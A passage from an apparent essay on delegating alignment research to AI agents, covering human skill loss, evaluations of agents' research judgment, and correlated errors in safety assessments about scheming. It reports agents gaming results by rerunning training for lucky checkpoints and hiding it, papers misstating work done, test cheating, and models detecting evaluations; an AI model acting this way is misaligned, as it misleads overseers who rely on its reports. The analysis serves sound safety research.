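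The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a slightly larger gap of 17 points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch an agent's mistakes. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably explains why they learned more. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. People without AI also scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, including seven years or more. Experienced researchers who use agents to enter an unfamiliar area may therefore also learn less about it.

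How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
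| Asked one or two questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The study also measured what people knew about one library minutes after using it, which is very different from research judgment. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents than with a chat assistant, because people using agents need to think less about what to ask. This seems likely, though they didn't test it.

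There is little evidence over longer periods. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning a web programming tool, in which students who relied more on AI learned less, though this may be because struggling students turned to AI more often. The paper also points out that the tasks junior programmers used to learn from, such as fixing bugs, are among the easiest to automate. The same is true in alignment research, where newcomers often started by running somebody else's evaluation on a new model.

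A newcomer could still learn a lot from finished studies, perhaps faster than by doing a few alone. But people who have never had to find out why an experiment failed will probably be poor at recognizing a failure that looks like a success. The trial of programmers supports this for debugging. Nobody knows whether it also applies to choosing research questions, which people may learn mostly from colleagues and from seeing which projects lead somewhere.

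### Keeping people in practice

The easiest remedy is for researchers to keep reading raw data and logs. In the flattery study, a person who reads 100 replies may notice the enthusiastic salespeople, who don't show up in the results table. Reading shows people what a model does, but it gives them little practice at tracing a fault to its cause. By Leike's account, Anthropic's researchers had mostly handed this reading to Claude by early 2026.

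Researchers could also repeat a sample of experiments by hand. In the earlier example of a 10-hour sweep, repeating one sweep in ten would add an average of one hour per sweep and reduce the time saved from 6.5 hours to 5.5, before counting undetected errors. It would also help the team estimate how many errors its usual checks miss. It is less clear whether it would preserve skill. After the Polish centers introduced AI, doctors still did an average of 34 examinations each without it in three months, but their detection rate apparently fell.

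For newcomers, the most obvious remedy is a training project without AI. This is slow, because a task an agent finishes overnight might take a trainee two weeks. The ban on AI also needs enforcement. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Those people were online workers paid a flat fee. Trainees who want to learn may be more likely to follow the rule, but they will also feel pressure to produce results.

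A total ban on AI help may be unnecessary. The programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. A trainee could follow the same rule for the flattery study, asking an agent to explain fine-tuning but writing the code and fixing the crashes alone.

Training could also provide the quick feedback that ordinary research lacks. A supervisor might plant a fault in an agent's finished experiment, such as test questions that also appear in the training data, and ask the trainee whether to believe the result. The trainee would learn the answer the same afternoon and could do dozens of these exercises in the time one project takes. Trainees would still need some real projects, because the exercises would teach only the kinds of fault the supervisor already knows about.

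No trial has yet compared these remedies among researchers. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that current data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across society, because records of AI use don't show what people can do without it. Fan proposes varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation, and then testing people without it. An alignment team that takes on several trainees a year could run a small version by testing how well they find planted faults, although it would take years to learn whether the trainees who did better also chose better research questions.

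## Is human research judgment still better than the AI's?

The proposed division leaves judgment to people on the assumption that they are better at it. Even if researchers keep their skills while agents do the hands-on work, the agents' judgment may catch up. Tests from 2026 suggest that people are still better at steering a whole project, but the newest models may already be better at designing a single study. The evidence on choosing research questions is harder to interpret because people disagree about which questions are good.

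### Two unpublished questions

The most detailed test is a "shadow evaluation" by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* An agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

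The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is being given data that no longer resembles the data it started with. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate GPU budget and open web access. It could also start other agents and request AI reviews of its drafts.

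The agents handled the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for more readable drafts. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

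The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. Neither rejection was narrow. A narrow one would mean little, since two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. The graders found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing hard to follow. They liked the literature reviews, though, and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

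### Five failures of judgment

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated a bad result as proof that the idea was wrong. The persona agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, got some encouraging results from the first, and dropped the other two after five hours.

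They also responded unimaginatively when an idea failed, usually by making a smaller claim instead of designing a better experiment. They rarely started over. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh, it argued that no signal inside the model could work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later considered most serious. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. We can't conclude that the AI reviewer was a good judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

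The other two failures were in using resources and following instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference.

A similar agent working on the flattery study might train one small model on 50 flattering replies, see no rise in lying, and conclude that flattery is harmless. The agent could write correct code and report its results honestly, so a checker who looked only for errors in execution would find nothing wrong.

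### How much can two papers show?

The software that runs an agent can limit a good model's performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tabular data using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it began to test one on a larger scale. It found real data with natural shifts, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But it made no new contribution and repeated nearly all the earlier failures.

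The evaluation covered only two research questions, and its graders weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

The lack of a human comparison seems more serious, since nobody gave a researcher the same six days. The original papers took far longer and used many more GPU hours, so the experiment shows that the agents fell short of a conference's standard but doesn't show whether a person could have met it in a week. More time probably wouldn't have made the agents' papers good enough, though, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents hadn't used all the time they had. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't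 just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the one working on tables to present its failures as a finding.

### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could match SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way of training a model. Neither had seen the SDPO paper.

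On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. That figure dropped to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains that fell outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own.

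Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but it didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. So an agent that already knew a good idea still had to recognize that early failures came from its implementation and not from the idea.

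The final score combines the quality of an idea with the skill of carrying it out, so it can't measure judgment separately. SDPO is also a hard standard to meet, because it worked well enough to become a paper, and the comparison leaves out every researcher who used 3,000 GPU-hours on an idea that failed.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

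One of Astra's mistakes was a clear failure of judgment. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on output length too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent that made the same mistake in the flattery study might report that flattery training makes models refuse to answer.

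The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have them judge research.

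These are one employer's standards, applied to a handful of tasks. An average of 82% also doesn't mean a person has only 18% of the work left, because the missing items may be the hardest ones, and someone has to find them before completing them.

### Following up on scientists' own ideas

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that scientists had chosen for them. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also stated what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Nine agents received the proposals and these criteria, along with the original papers, code and data, and had no time limit. About half of the problems required the agent to decide what experiment would answer the question.

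None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Papers most often failed this check because they described work the agent hadn't done, didn't match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. Only three agents passed it on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers, yet Opus 4.8, the model in their main runs, never passed Lee and colleagues' integrity check. Kirgis and colleagues looked for distortion that made a conclusion more attractive, whereas Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any serious mismatch with its records. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the lead agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the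 paper.

The complete failure in *Into the Unknown* partly reflects strict grading, because a single unmet condition makes a paper invalid. No scientist wrote a follow-up under the same rules, so we don't know how many human papers would pass. The grader was also an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, the same model that powered the agent with the best integrity record. Still, Lee and colleagues found familiar weaknesses in the logs: agents checked their own work too leniently, backtracked too little and made the task smaller without saying so.

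### Better designs, but not better questions

The best evidence that models have overtaken experts at part of the job comes from political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, a test named after the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's former advisor. Hall and Myers showed 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

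PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. But from January 2026, almost all new frontier models from the two companies proposed designs that graders preferred to his. The models had learned to look for natural experiments, where an accident of law or history separates similar groups. They still mostly lost to Snyder on the second question.

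The design result is impressive, but it somewhat overstates the models' ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the field's methods have improved since. The published studies were also limited to data that existed, while a proposal can look excellent even if it would fail in practice.

The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a usable target for models. Disagreement alone wouldn't explain why the models lost, because graders choosing at random would have preferred the models' questions about half the time. Perhaps the AI graders shared a preference that the people didn't. Either way, the division of labor leaves choosing questions to people, although their skill at this is harder to show than their skill at any other part of the job.

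### Do models already choose experiments better than experts?

Hall and Myers also mention a much stronger claim, that AI has become twice as good at directing its own research every three months since late 2025 and has overtaken human experts. It comes from a chart of "experimental research taste" that P-Zero posted on X in October 2026. Hall and Myers cite it as a result about AI research and development, which they consider a much cleaner field than political science.

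A chart is weak evidence for a claim this broad. Its meaning depends on who the experts were, how long they had to choose, and how anyone decided which choice was better. Judgment also has no natural unit, so a claim that it doubled needs a defined measure. The claim could be true of picking the next experiment when results are easy to score, and still be little evidence about running a project.

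The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* attributes a similar finding to Anthropic. In real research sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly proposed a better next step than the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos did so in 60%. These figures depend heavily on which moments Anthropic selected. If it chose moments when researchers were about to make a mistake, the models would look much better than they are.

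Good next steps also don't necessarily add up to a good project. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agents kept adding robustness checks and qualifying claims. Each step was a sensible response to the latest criticism, but someone needed to abandon the approach.

### Predicting results and ranking ideas

*You can't skip exploration* describes research taste as a learned feel for the value of information, meaning how much an experiment is likely to teach. Suppose the flattery team can either repeat its main comparison, which takes 100 GPU-hours and has a 5% chance of changing its conclusion, or retest the existing copies without the role-play, which takes 10 GPU-hours and has a 30% chance. Per GPU-hour, the retest is 60 times as likely to change the conclusion.

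Comparing predictions with results is an objective way to measure judgment, but it doesn't test whether the experiment was worth running. A model could be right 95% of the time by predicting that a repeated experiment will agree with the original, and still recommend the wrong experiment. People aren't reliable forecasters. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper, but most were far too pessimistic about the engineering.

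Another way to test research judgment is to rank ideas and see which succeed. *TastyBench* took 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and had a model repeatedly choose the better of two, based on a summary of each paper's core approach. It then compared the model's ranking with how quickly the papers gathered citations in their first 15 months. Citations are easy to count, but they also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how famous the authors are. The test also drew only on papers with at least 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model would recognize an idea that would fail.

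Expert graders can consider problems that citations don't reflect, such as a badly chosen comparison. But expert grading is slow, and Si and colleagues' experiment suggests that experts can't reliably judge an idea before anyone tries it, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Can search replace taste?

Research taste, the ability to tell in advance which ideas will work, matters most when experiments take a lot of time or compute. If an agent can test hundreds of ideas with little of either, and a score reliably identifies the good ones, the agent may not need taste. Suppose 20% of a researcher's ideas work and only 5% of an agent's do, but the agent can test ten times as many. Suppose also that the score passes every good idea and 5% of bad ones.

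| | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that at least one works | 49% | 79% |
| Average number of real successes | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Average number of false successes | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The agent is more likely to find something that works, despite its worse research taste. But nearly half of its apparent successes are false, compared with about a sixth of the researcher's. Search wins easily if the score is perfectly accurate, but if the score is poor, somebody still needs the judgment to tell real successes from false ones.

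Search has already beaten experts in some areas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made a piece of GPU code more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best people "but executed better". Anthropic's August agents also beat researchers' untested ideas for reducing alignment failures.

Even in a search, judgment affects how fast an agent improves. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, partly because they chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more carefully. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

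Searching through many ideas for the one that scores best can't replace research judgment when there is no usable score, for example, when someone has to decide whether a model that makes fewer false statements is more honest.

### Results that newer models have overtaken

Some of this evidence is out of date. Kirgis and colleagues' main runs used Opus 4.8, and *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* suggests later models are more inventive. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its staff test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. On the same test, Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher in November than Fable 5.1 did in October.

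Reporting has improved too. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on nearly twice as many papers as GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra was also the judge, which may explain some of the difference.

It isn't clear that better models avoid settling too early. *Into the Unknown* again found that models backtracked too little, and even in November the models in Epoch AI's staff test relied on their first attempts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic has already released successors to both.

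An alignment team can run its own test instead of waiting for published ones. It could give each new model the question from a study the team has finished but not yet released. The researchers who ran the study would then grade both the model's result and a colleague's attempt made in the same number of days, without knowing which is which.

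## Do correct parts add up to a correct conclusion about alignment?

A company deciding whether a new model is safe to release may have to combine hundreds of studies, because no single one will settle the matter. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal), and it could be a formal report or one person's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research and every study's stated uncertainty is correct.

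The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies.
2. Judging what a proxy shows is a hard-to-supervise task, so reviewers will miss some errors.
3. Different studies tend to be wrong for the same reasons, especially when similar agents carry them out.
4. A company may discover that its assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous model.

Experiments on proxies require judgments that checking the code can't replace. Suppose an agent trains a small model to deceive people and finds a way to detect the deception. Someone still has to decide how far the result applies to a much larger model that nobody trained to deceive. If they get this wrong, the mistake carries over to every assessment that relies on the experiment.

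Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more errors in agents' work than in people's, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. These reasons are plausible, but no study has compared how many errors reviewers miss in alignment research by agents and by people. The paper's examples mostly show that agents make errors. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch.

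The premise about late discovery matters most for models that can do irreversible harm. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Companies have also learned a lot from released models that misbehaved, because so far those models have rarely been able to do catastrophic damage. How much longer companies can learn this way depends on how suddenly models become dangerous, which nobody knows. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents also helps assess the next, so one mistaken assessment can undermine later ones.

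### Small errors across many steps

Suppose agents carry out 12 steps of the flattery study, from the literature search to the final plots, and each step has a 2% chance of containing an error that the checks miss. That would be a good record. If checkers catch half of all errors, it means the agents make a mistake in only one step in 25. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the study contains at least one undetected error is

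1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 21.5%.

To bring this below 5%, the team would have to reduce the chance for each step to about 0.4%.

Many errors, such as a wrong label on a plot, don't affect the conclusion. If only a quarter of the undetected errors do, the chance that a study contains at least one of them is about 6%. The chance that a study contains any error is also lower than the formula suggests when errors have a common cause. In the extreme case, an agent that misreads the plan gets all 12 steps wrong and otherwise makes no mistakes, so only 2% of studies contain an error.

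### Ten studies with the same flaw

When several studies support the same conclusion, they are weaker evidence if their errors could have a common cause. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten may assume the same theory of what drives a model's behavior. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

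Suppose each of a team's ten studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a shared flaw has a 5% chance of making every study wrong. The chance that all of them are wrong then can't fall below 5%, however many studies the team adds. If each study's overall chance of being wrong is still 10% and the studies are otherwise independent, the chance that all are wrong is 5.01% after three studies, and the other seven barely lower it.

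Complete agreement should make a reader slightly more suspicious of a shared flaw. Without one, ten studies of this quality would all be right only about 58% of the time, because at least one would often go wrong on its own. If each study gives a yes or a no and all ten agree, the chance that they are all wrong is about 8%.

Suppose ten agents repeat the flattery study with different models, training data and random seeds, and none finds that flattery training increases lying. If each study had a 21.5% chance of a hidden error and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten contained one would be about one in five million. Repetition therefore protects well against independent errors. But suppose all ten studies use questions that look like an exam. The flattery-trained copies might recognize the test and answer honestly, yet lie to real customers. This worry is reasonable because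 Baek and colleagues found that sycophancy training made models better at picking up signs of an evaluation. If the copies did behave this way, the company would reach the wrong conclusion even if every script was correct and every agent followed its plan.

People's studies share flaws too. All four of the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined had data leakage, though in different forms. We need to know how likely a shared flaw is in a body of alignment research, and how much more likely it is when agents produce the research. The 5% above is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Ten agreeing studies would be strong evidence if it were 0.1%, but a poor basis for releasing a powerful model if it were 20%.

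The risk can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. They suggest borrowing a method from engineering, in which safety analysts draw a network showing which evidence depends on which assumptions. This helps with assumptions that someone has noticed. A company could instead have an agent select a few key papers for people to study closely, but then the verdict depends on the agent's judgment of which papers matter.

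### Do different models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to use agents from several companies. The best evidence on whether this works comes from AI models that judge short pieces of text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

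effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Similar estimates for panels of ten people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the data set.

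Some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But the effective number was also about two on a test with fixed correct answers. Choosing one model from each family didn't help, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5%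 of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Independence therefore isn't enough if the extra judges are much less accurate.

A different kind of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors, though it covers only two decision models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake, and that it overrates models from its own provider the most.

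These tests used sentence sorting, text grading and multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often two agents would misinterpret an alignment experiment in the same way. They do show that a team shouldn't assume its agents make independent errors just because they come from different companies.

### Does testing the result avoid the problem?

*Automation collapse* argues that if agents invent a safety method and people test the models it produces, people are left with much the same assurance work as if they had designed the method themselves. The tests are proxies, so people still need an argument that an unsafe method would fail the tests. That argument has to cover the whole arrangement, including what the agents can do and how they might exploit the tests.

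In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, the winning method for reducing deception also worked on an unseen test, which is good evidence that it improves the measured behavior. To conclude that a powerful model trained this way would be honest, Anthropic would also need an argument that a dishonest model couldn't pass the same tests. Limiting how hard the agents search doesn't remove this need, because someone still has to explain why the limit is strict enough.

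Alternatively, people could check the agents' own reasoning about why a method is safe. *Automation collapse* accepts that this could provide real assurance, but the assurance would depend more on people's ability to follow the reasoning. The paper recommends first looking for a less automated version of the same plan, which would be easier to analyze and might work with weaker models.

The essay's claim is about showing that alignment methods are safe, and it accepts that automation could make finding methods much faster. The essay may somewhat overstate how much work remains. If people can establish once that a set of tests catches unsafe methods, agents can use those tests on many proposals. But the tests then have to be extremely reliable. If they pass 1% of unsafe methods and agents submit 150 unsafe methods, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. No one has measured this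 error rate for methods meant to align models more capable than today's.

*Automation collapse* also raises the possibility that a person could see that each step of a long process is safe without knowing whether the whole process is. Experiments with split questions give some idea of what can go wrong.

### What people and models miss when they see only a part

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument together if each of them saw only one step. An expert read a movie review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to be sound. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

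At best, this procedure classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Ought chose the passing marks for that result after seeing the data, and other choices gave accuracies as low as 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Under one set of passing marks, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

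One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, and no quote can show that something is missing. A conclusion about honesty could fail in the same way if one study showed that a model lies less, another showed that it knows the truth, and none showed that it was trying to be honest.

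A language model also lost some accuracy when it split questions into parts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model from 2023 on 1,200 questions. The model got 86.0% right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 85.6% when it split each question into parts but could still see everything. When it answered each part separately, without seeing the rest, it got 81.8% right, so most of the loss came from the missing context.

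However, answering the parts separately made the model less sensitive to cues that could bias its answer, such as a suggestion from the user. These cues reduced accuracy by 11.3 points with ordinary reasoning but by only 3.6 points with separate answers. In the flattery study, this would be a reason to keep whoever reads the transcripts from knowing which result the team hopes to find.

Members of a group may never mention facts that the others need. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of AI agents problems where each agent had some facts that the others lacked. In one problem, the group has to choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge,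 but together they do.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On three of the problems, groups of people got 38.5% of their answers right after discussion, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. The shared facts pointed to a wrong answer by design, so these figures exaggerate how much accuracy a normal project would lose. The models are also no longer current.

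The agents could combine the facts once they had them. On 18 of the problems, groups using GPT-4.1 improved from 3.7% to 92.6% accuracy when each agent had to reveal everything at the start. Accuracy rose to 80% with a lighter procedure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summarized the best evidence before voting.

An alignment team could easily copy this procedure. The agent that wrote the test questions might report that they resemble an exam, and the agent that ran the sweep might report that one copy kept asking whether it was in a test. Either remark might seem minor on its own. The procedure won't help if no agent notices anything odd.

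### Can ordinary science handle the problem?

Carlsmith makes the most developed case for optimism, based on people's good record of judging experimental science. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists and neuroscientists, since they can examine a model's internal activity, change it and repeat an experiment at computer speed. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and other groups can test an explanation of this result by using it to predict the effects of new training. Similarly, someone could expose the flaw in the ten flattery studies by testing the copies in conversations that don't look like an exam.

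This reply works best for individual findings. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Carlsmith also agrees that mistakes could be more serious here than in capabilities research, where a team can usually repeat a failed training run.

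But agents could also run huge numbers of experiments that might improve the methods people use for the conceptual part. They could take questions with known answers, argue for both the right and the wrong answer, and measure whether a person who doesn't know the answer reaches the right one. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed. They could also train a model on easy problems, check it on harder ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard for people to check.

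This is a strong reason to automate experimental work first, but it depends on how well a method that works on questions with known answers will work on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can measure this directly, because that would require the missing answers. Carlsmith's sequence of increasingly hard problems provides indirect evidence, which weakens as the gap between the last checkable problem and the real one grows.

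A team can also reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using several independent methods. For example, it could ask the flattery-trained copies questions and also look inside them for signs that they represent a statement as false while making it. Suppose each method has a 5% chance of a flaw that ruins every study using it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both methods fail is 0.25%. If a flaw in one raises the chance of a flaw in the other to 40%, the chance that both fail is 2%. They might fail together if, for example, both relied on the same mistaken list of what the model has learned.

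Researchers could measure some of these quantities on finished research. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires judging how far the events depend on each other. In a third proposal, an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have much less to check, but if the original studies shared a flaw, the new ones could perfectly reproduce the flawed conclusions.

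## How much of a researcher's time do the delegable steps take?

Combining many studies into one verdict may require judgment that nobody can hand to an agent, but it may not take many hours. Agents can take over most of a researcher's work if 30 of 40 weekly hours go to code, but not if only ten do.

Nobody seems to have published a study that timed alignment researchers at work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would recognize what AI researchers are doing from their screens and add up the hours, but the software doesn't exist yet. The closest evidence comes from interviews, records of how scientists use AI, and experiments with programmers.

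### Estimates from 2024

In 2024, David Owen interviewed AI researchers for Epoch AI about what their work involves and when AI might take it over. Chan and colleagues roughly follow Owen in dividing the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analyzing the results. We can't tell from this division how long each part takes.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined a company where 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, while the computing power for experiments grew only at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One expected that a large project from their past would finish only 50% faster, taking two-thirds of the original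 calendar time. Another expected a tenfold speedup.

The researchers also guessed how much faster experiments would go if they never had bugs. One said 5%, which would mean bugs take up about 5% of the time experiments take. Two others said two to five times, which would mean 50–80%. Part of the gap may come from how broadly they defined a bug, since a broad definition includes running an experiment and then realizing that the question was misguided. Noticing that kind of bug takes research judgment, unlike fixing a crash, which an agent can do.

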